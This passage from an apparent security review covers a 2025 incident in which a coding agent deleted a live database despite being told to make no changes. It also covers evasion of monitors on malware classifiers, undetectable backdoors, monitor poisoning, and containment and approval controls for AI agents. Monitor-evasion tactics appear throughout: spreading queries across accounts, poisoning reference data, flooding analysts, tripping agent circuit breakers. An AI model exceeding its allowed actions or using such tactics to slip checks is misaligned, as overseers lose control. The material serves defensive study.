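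Monitoring for similar files can warn of evasion before the attacker uses the successful file, but only if the software can tell which submissions come from the same attacker. NIST reported that recent black-box evasion techniques needed fewer than 1,000 queries. If the software raises an alarm at 50 similar files per account, an attacker can avoid it by spreading 1,000 queries across 21 accounts. Comparing files from all accounts would make this harder to hide, but would also group together unrelated customers who submit versions of the same popular program. Software developers also have good reasons to scan many similar files. For example, they may keep changing a program until a false positive disappears.

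Query monitoring cannot detect an attacker who tests files only on a private copy of the product or on a substitute model. Poisoning through a shared platform may also require no queries to the vendor's model.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A backdoor scanner examines the finished model or its training data for signs of a trigger. One common method searches for a single small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs:

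minimise over t: average loss(f(x + t), harmless) + λ × size(t)

Here t is the possible trigger, x is a malicious file's feature list, and the loss is low when the model f labels the changed file harmless. If a very small t makes f label most malware harmless, the scanner reports a possible backdoor.

Malware classifiers can have such weaknesses without any poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot calculated one set of feature changes and applied it to all the malware in the original training set. They tested the altered malware on a clean classifier and on one trained with harmless files that contained the same changes. The table gives results for changes calculated with a substitute classifier.

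| Data and limit on the changes | Malware that passed the clean classifier | Malware that passed the poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small (0.25) | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, medium (0.5) | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, large (1) | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

A scanner that looked for these changes could report a backdoor in either classifier. The vendor would want to know about the weakness anyway, but the alarm would not show that anyone had poisoned the model. To use the alarm as evidence of poisoning, the vendor would need to know what size of change is normal for clean classifiers of the same type.

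Scanners can also miss real backdoors. A search for a small trigger that works on most malware may overlook a large trigger, or one that works only on the attacker's own malware. The selective backdoor in Jigsaw Puzzle evaded the detector MNTD, and filters for planted files did little against Severi's combined attack on LightGBM. A better scanner might catch these attacks, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical scanner.

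### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays an outside provider to train a classifier. The provider secretly plants a backdoor and keeps a key that lets it reverse the classifier's verdict on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which covers the tests anyone could realistically run on a large model.

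The paper has separate results for testers who can only submit inputs and for those who can inspect the whole model. In the first case, the provider can backdoor any classifier with a digital signature, a value that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The modified classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs whatever the provider chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

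A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who inspects the model might still notice the signature-checking code, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

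The stronger result covers a tester who has the training data and every parameter of the model. It applies to specific training methods, including random Fourier features, which produce a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The numbers in g_i and b_i are random, and training sets only the weights w_i. A dishonest provider follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a different distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Since

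cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

every term changes sign, and so does the verdict. Distinguishing the rigged random numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron, based on a different hardness assumption.

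*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that these training methods are so specific that the 2022 results for testers with full access do not apply to deep learning models in general. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the lattice-based backdoor because it gives its owner no real advantage. An attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than inputs made with the key. The 2026 paper presents a backdoor with a provably large advantage. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the general approach to convolutional networks and transformers, two widely used types of network.

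The proofs concern a malicious trainer, not an outsider who can only submit files. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning probably would not meet their standard of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can detect traces of them. Their results are most relevant when a company buys a model or pays someone else to train one. They do not rule out a vendor detecting the effects of planted malware samples.

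### Checks that remain possible

Inspecting a model has been proved insufficient, so records of its training are more valuable. With verified training, the provider proves that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The company must also supply the random numbers or make sure that nobody rigged them, because the lattice-based backdoor changes only those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes far more computing than ordinary training. Verified training is also much harder to apply when the company is paying for the provider's expertise and can't specify the procedure itself.

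For its own models, a company can do a simpler version of this check by recording the data, code, settings and random numbers behind each update. It can then compare any unexpected change with those records, or have a separate team repeat the training. It can also record a cryptographic hash of each approved model file. The hash is a short value that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A mismatch is much clearer evidence of tampering than drift, but neither a matching hash nor a signature on the finished model rules out poisoned training data.

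A company can also try to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on several noisy copies of an input and averages the results. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, that change should have little effect. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change.

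Further training may fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under ordinary gradient-based training. A malicious provider could use this to protect a signature backdoor. The repair methods described earlier may still work against attackers who only poisoned the data.

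### Poisoning the monitor

A monitor that learns from recent data can have the same weakness as the model it watches. In the earlier p-value example, 4 of 100 reference files were at least as unusual as the new file, so p was 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05, and Transcendent held the file. If an attacker gets two more harmless files that are at least as unusual into the reference set, p rises to 6/102, or 0.059, and the malicious file passes without any change to it or the classifier. CADE has a similar weakness, since Yang, Guo and colleagues assume that its training data contains no poisoned or mislabelled samples.

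Some update loops make it easy for an attacker to influence the monitor. In the poisoning tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the company retrained both its classifier and its drift detector on data that included the files the detector had ranked as most unusual. An attacker could therefore get files into the training data by making them look like drift.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. In a CADE monitor that reduced each Windows file to eight numbers, the average distance of the attacker's malware from the centre of the harmless class rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files grew from 100 to 1,000. According to the researchers, the network had too little room near the centre to tell the planted files apart, so it moved them outwards. With a monitor that used 128 numbers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The protection was an unintended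 effect of the monitor's size, so a company shouldn't rely on it.

An attacker can also overload the analysts who examine the monitor's alarms. If they can label 80 files a day and the monitor normally holds 26 for review, an attacker who submits 100 strange but harmless files will fill the queue. If the analysts then examine only the most unusual files, even unusual malware can escape review when the decoys are more unusual.

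If the company kept the monitor's reference data separate from the update loop, files that enter the loop couldn't shift both the monitor and the model. The company would have to collect the reference data from sources the attacker can't influence and update it less often. The monitor would then raise more false alarms as legitimate software changed, and the company would have to check for poisoning again each time it refreshed the data.

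## Designs for the whole system: updating, limiting and recovering learned components

A company that can't tell whether an attacker has compromised its model still has to decide how to release updates, what the model may do without approval and how to undo its mistakes. Four recent proposals deal with these decisions, but only one includes an experiment.

*Adaptive AI-Driven Learning Architecture for Real Time Detection and Prevention* (Okanda and Muriithi, 2026) describes a detector that filters out poisoned data and keeps retraining itself. NIST is preparing voluntary guidance, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, first drafted by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice on AI agents published in September 2026 by specialists from Amazon Web Services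 (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what goes wrong when similar models write, protect and test the same software.

| Proposal | Main recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Okanda and Muriithi | Detect poisoning and evasion, and retrain continually | Simulated attacks on existing datasets |
| NIST's draft profile | Manage AI risks within the company's existing security programme | Advice, developed through workshops and public comments |
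| SANS and AWS | Check every action an agent requests, using software outside the model | Advice, with no reported tests |
| Ghanem | Measure whether checks fail together, and limit automation according to the harm it could do | Analysis of earlier studies, with no new experiment |

### How Okanda and Muriithi obtained 89.1%

The system looks for poisoned training data by grouping similar items and flagging any that lie too far from the centre of their group. It also uses a robust form of PCA to flag items with unusual features. To resist evasion, five neural networks vote on each item, and the system flags uncertain verdicts for review. It then retrains on the data it accepted and the attacks it caught.

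The researchers created three kinds of poisoning with a standard software toolkit.

| Type of poisoning | Items planted | Planted items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 5,000 | 89.4% |
| Flipped labels | 5,000 | 86.7% |
| Backdoor | 2,500 | 91.2% |

The reported 89.1% is the plain average of the last column. It is the share of planted items that the system flagged, not the share of attacks it stopped. If a vendor collected a million training files, 1,000 of them planted, then at the reported detection rate and false positive rate (3.8%) the system would remove 891 planted files and about 38,000 clean ones. That would leave 109 planted files in the training set. The Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor needed only about 100, though in a smaller training set.

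Okanda and Muriithi do not describe an attacker who adapted to their system. Such an attacker could plant items just inside the distance limit. Because the system sets that limit from the average and spread of recent normal items, the planted items might gradually raise it, much as slow poisoning shifted the backbone detector.

In the evasion tests, which also used standard attacks, the system classified 87.4% of altered items correctly, compared with 68.2% for a model trained on adversarial examples and 48.8% for a static detector. The paper's headline claim is a 43.7% improvement over static detectors, but these figures give a gain of 38.6 percentage points, or 79% in relative terms. Without the feedback loop, which learns from past attacks, poisoning detection fell to 83.4% and evasion accuracy to 83.2%, so the loop helped, but most of the performance came from the other components.

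The paper also overstates the protection from voting. It argues that an attacker must fool all five networks, so a 30% chance against each would become 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But the majority decides the verdict, so fooling three is enough. The attacker's chance is therefore about 16% if the networks fail independently, and still 30% if they all fail on the same inputs.

### Advice from NIST, SANS and AWS

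NIST's draft Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists data provenance checks, controls on model configuration and human oversight among the draft's safeguards. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes these as recommended considerations, not requirements.

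The public comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft that year. In mid-November, the web page for the project, which NIST now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) A company can already use the draft as a checklist, but it will probably change.

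The SANS and AWS advice is more specific. It mainly recommends "default deny", in which a separate policy program refuses every tool call that no rule allows. Low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high, but high-impact actions need human approval regardless of confidence. Requiring approval makes sense because planted text can make a model confident but wrong. SANS and AWS report no tests, but the NetInjectBench results offer some support for checks outside the model.

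The advice also warns against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. A SOC assistant that reads logs usually has the first two already, so the company should remove its ability to communicate externally. Monitoring takes longer to set up. Help Net Security reports that companies should collect at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning detection rules, and points out that the riskiest agents will be running during that time.

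### Why two layers may be little better than one

A second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Applied to two detectors whose chances of missing attack x are m₁(x) and m₂(x), it becomes

P(both miss) = average(m₁) × average(m₂) + covariance(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive if both detectors tend to find the same attacks difficult. Suppose 10% of attacks are difficult, and each detector misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall, so a company that assumed independence would expect both to miss 1%. They actually both miss

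(0.1 × 0.82²) + (0.9 × 0.02²) ≈ 6.8%

A company can measure how much two detectors' misses overlap by running 10,000 known attacks through both. If each misses 1,000 and their misses are independent, about 100 attacks should get past both. If 676 do, that is 6.8 times as many, and the second detector adds much less than its own detection rate suggests. The ratio may be higher for new attacks, since an intruder can search for one that gets past both.

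A second model from another vendor may still fail in the same cases as the first, because vendors often train on overlapping data or build on the same base model. Ghanem cites a study in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Majority votes among three versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131, but many failures still coincided. In another study he cites, combining five models gave less than half the improvement expected if they had failed independently. Both studies concerned generated code, and neither had passed peer review when he wrote. His broader claim that similar models fail together when they build, defend and test a system remains a hypothesis.

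Hand-written rules and checks against trusted records don't share a model's training, so they are more likely to fail on different attacks from the ones that fool the model. But each covers only a narrow set of attacks. For example, a rule that rejects unapproved firewall changes won't stop a malicious email attachment.

### One update from data to rollback

For example, when a vendor updates a malware classifier, it first checks the new training data, applying its source limits and updating its provenance records. It then trains the model and keeps enough records for another team to repeat the process.

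The training system then computes a cryptographic hash of the update and signs it with a private key. Each endpoint holds the matching public key, so it can check that the update came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. The signature should cover the thresholds and feature-extraction code as well as the model, because an attacker could disable detection by changing only a threshold.

The vendor runs the signed update against its canary set and compares the verdicts with the current model's. If the results are acceptable, a second person or team adds a release signature. Endpoints require both signatures, so an intruder who takes over only the training system can't release a model. But there are two keys to protect, and an urgent release may have to wait for the second signer.

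An old model's signature remains valid, so an attacker who can interfere with updates might roll endpoints back to a version with a known weakness. To prevent this, endpoints reject any model with a lower version number than the current one. To restore an old model, the vendor must therefore sign it again under a higher number.

The release then goes to a small group of machines before the rest. Each machine keeps the previous model and returns to it automatically if the new one repeatedly crashes. Ghanem would let software deploy a tested patch in stages with automatic rollback. He would require a named owner to approve retraining a detection model, however, because attackers can influence its training data.

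### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a small configuration file that specified which behaviour the company's endpoint software should look for. It contained no retrained model, and nobody had attacked CrowdStrike.

The CrowdStrike file relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it shouldn't have, and because the software ran in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the file because of a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

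A staged rollout would have limited the damage, but signing would not have helped, because the file really came from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike released full versions of its software in stages but sent this kind of file to all customers at once to respond quickly to new threats. If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files too. The same precaution applies to a new model, a changed threshold or a hand-written rule, since any of them can block essential software on every machine.

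### How long to wait before releasing an update everywhere

Suppose a company with 100,000 machines tests each update on 1% of them for two hours before releasing it to the rest. A faulty update reaches 1,000 machines instead of 100,000. But if malware is infecting 50 machines an hour and the update would have stopped it, the delay allows about 100 extra infections.

Let p be the chance that the update is faulty, and k the cost of one infection divided by the cost of one machine receiving a faulty update. If the trial always reveals a fault, waiting is worthwhile when

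99,000 × p > 100 × k

If a faulty update and an infection cost the same, delaying the update is better once the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.1%. That threshold rises to about 2% if an infection costs 20 times as much as a faulty update, and to about 10% if it costs 100 times as much. These thresholds apply only when the update would stop an active outbreak. If only one update in ten would, they fall to a tenth, because delaying the other nine does little harm.

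The calculation supports a trial for routine updates and a shorter one in an emergency. A 30-minute trial would allow 25 infections instead of 100, and it should still reveal a fault that crashes machines immediately. If the malware's rate of spread doubled every hour, each additional hour of delay would allow twice as many infections as the hour before.

A short trial can miss slower or rarer problems. If a fault affects one machine in 500, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one affected machine. A trial that uses only laptops can't detect a fault that affects only servers. A two-hour trial also won't reveal that the new model blocks a program the accounts department runs at the end of each month. A backdoor will probably stay hidden, because the attacker has no reason to use the trigger during the trial.

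### How attackers provoke automatic responses

An attacker can also harm a company by triggering its automatic defences against something legitimate. Suppose a network monitor blocks any address that appears to send attack traffic. An attacker can send such traffic with a payroll provider's address forged as the sender, and the monitor will block the provider. This works best with protocols that don't require a reply. The company can make this attack harder by blocking an address only after the sender has completed a two-way connection.

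Account lockouts are even easier to exploit. If five wrong passwords lock an account, an attacker with 2,000 staff usernames can lock everyone out with 10,000 attempts, which takes about 17 minutes at ten attempts a second. Slowing down repeated attempts would limit password guessing without giving the attacker such an easy way to block staff.

Quarantine can also destroy useful evidence or interrupt services. An attacker might send a web request containing text that a scanner recognises as malicious. The server writes the request to its log, and the scanner may then quarantine the entire log. The scanner has correctly recognised the text, so a more accurate model wouldn't help. The company needs a different response for log files, such as copying the suspicious entry and leaving the file in place.

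Attackers can exploit the safeguards on AI agents. SANS and AWS recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when its behaviour crosses a threshold. An intruder who can repeatedly trigger the breaker could get an assistant in a security operations centre (SOC) suspended just before an attack. Suspension is safer than letting a hijacked agent continue, but the SOC needs enough staff, or simpler software, to handle alerts while the agent is offline.

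### Limits on automatic responses

The table gives five ways to limit the damage from a wrong or provoked response.

| Limit | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Quarantine a file instead of deleting it | Storage, and somebody may restore real malware |
| Automatic expiry | Remove an address block after 30 minutes | A real attacker can return |
| Rate cap | Disconnect at most 20 machines an hour | Slower response to a large outbreak |
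| Protected assets | Never disconnect login or backup servers automatically | An intruder on one of them has more time |
| Human approval | Ask an analyst before disabling an administrator's account | Delay, and tired reviewers may approve mistakes |

A rate cap is particularly useful against faulty updates. If a new model wrongly identifies a common program as malware on all 100,000 machines, a cap of 20 disconnections an hour lets the software disconnect only 20 of them in the first hour. The software should then stop and alert an analyst instead of disconnecting another 20 every hour. The same cap would be too low for the outbreak in the earlier example, because 30 of the 50 machines infected each hour would stay connected until someone raised the cap.

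Protected assets are exempt from automatic response, so they need a faster human one. Otherwise, an attacker who learns which machines are on the protected list can hide on them. The company should keep the list short and prevent the model or agent from editing it.

The proposals differ on when to require human approval. SANS and AWS would send every high-impact action to a person. If the company has tested automatic restoration, Ghanem would let software disconnect a production machine without approval, but he would require approval otherwise. He also allows automatic blocks that expire, within limits that an accountable person sets in advance. His approach is more practical when data is leaving the network and nobody is available to approve a response, provided that restoration works in production, where a machine that restarted perfectly in a test may still lose an hour of customer orders.

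Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite being told not to make changes. The owner recovered the data from a snapshot. SANS and AWS recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that a hijacked agent can't delete both the database and its backups.

Human approval also needs testing. Ghanem recommends recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's recommendation, and occasionally adding known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. He predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve each one. That is plausible, but he hasn't tested it, and a later check can't prevent an irreversible action.

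### Recovery after poisoning

Restoring the previous day's model often fixes a faulty update, but it may not help after poisoning, because that model may have learned from the same bad data. The company must work out when the attack began, which can be long before anyone noticed it.

Suppose a vendor retrains its malware classifier every week. In week 40, an analyst discovers a backdoor and links it to files from one account. Provenance records show that the account submitted its first file in week 31. The vendor stops automatic retraining, preserves the current model and data as evidence, and restores the model from week 30.

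That model lacks ten weeks of learning. If it loses accuracy as fast as the ordinary classifier that Incer and colleagues tested, it might detect about 3 percentage points less malware than an up-to-date one. The vendor can use hand-written rules to detect the most important new malware until it has retrained the model.

Next, the vendor removes the account's files and searches for the same pattern in files from other sources, since the attacker may have used several accounts. It must also clean the canary set, the reference data for drift detectors and any replay buffer. Otherwise the next model could relearn the backdoor, or a contaminated monitor could fail to detect it. If the vendor can't identify the planted files, it may have to discard all data added since week 30 and collect replacements.

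After retraining, the vendor has to recheck past verdicts. If the poisoned versions scanned a million files a day for ten weeks, it has 70 million verdicts to review. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 70,000 false alerts. The vendor should start with files that contain the backdoor's pattern, then examine files that the poisoned model passed but that both the week-30 model and the repaired model flag. It can do this only if it kept the files, or at least their extracted features, for the whole period.

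Companies that used the classifier also need to investigate machines where the missed malware ran, because repairing the model doesn't remove an intruder who has already stolen passwords or installed other software. If the compromised component was a SOC assistant, analysts should reopen the alerts it closed. SANS and AWS recommend storing every prompt, tool call and response in logs that nobody can alter, which would let analysts reconstruct the assistant's decisions.

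Official guidance on this kind of recovery is still in preparation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop held in May and listed an update to the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that related guidance would cover incidents involving training data, models and agents. Until that guidance is published, a company should rehearse recovery by planting harmless marked files in a test copy of its training data and timing its staff as they trace and remove them.

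### Whether to harden models, contain them or fix ordinary security first

Few companies can afford to do everything at once. A simple model of an intrusion helps compare the options:

chance of serious harm = P(model misses attack) × P(attack then works) × P(intruder reaches something valuable)

Each probability assumes that the attacker has passed the previous step. If the three probabilities are 20%, 50% and 40%, the chance of serious harm is 4%. Halving any one of them reduces that chance to 2%, so the best investment is in whichever one the company can halve most cheaply.

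Hardening reduces the first probability. It matters most when the model's verdict is the main protection, as with a mail filter that processes a million messages a day, too many for people to review. Some methods, such as monotonic classifiers and retraining on PIPETTE's varied attacks, have performed well in tests. Hardening lowers accuracy in some designs, requires repeated training and testing, and leaves the model exposed to attacks that the designer didn't anticipate.

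Containment mainly reduces the last probability. The company doesn't need to know how an attacker will mislead the model, which makes containment the better first investment for agents, especially since their measured resistance varies so much between tests. But a contained agent is less useful, somebody has to maintain its permissions, and approvals slow urgent work. Containment also does little when a mail filter passes a convincing request for a fraudulent payment.

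Ordinary security measures can reduce the last two probabilities. If a company has installed the relevant software update, the exploit may fail even if every detector misses it. Separate networks, limited account privileges and strong login checks protect against intruders whether or not they attack a model. But updates interrupt services, old equipment may not support them, and staff lose time when the company removes access they are used to having.

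A company that buys its security models should usually put ordinary security first, because it can't retrain those models and its other systems need protection anyway. That work should include restricting any agent that can change those systems. The vendor has a much stronger reason to pay for hardening and for a slower, more careful release process, because a weakness in its model can expose every customer at once, as the CylancePROTECT bypass did.
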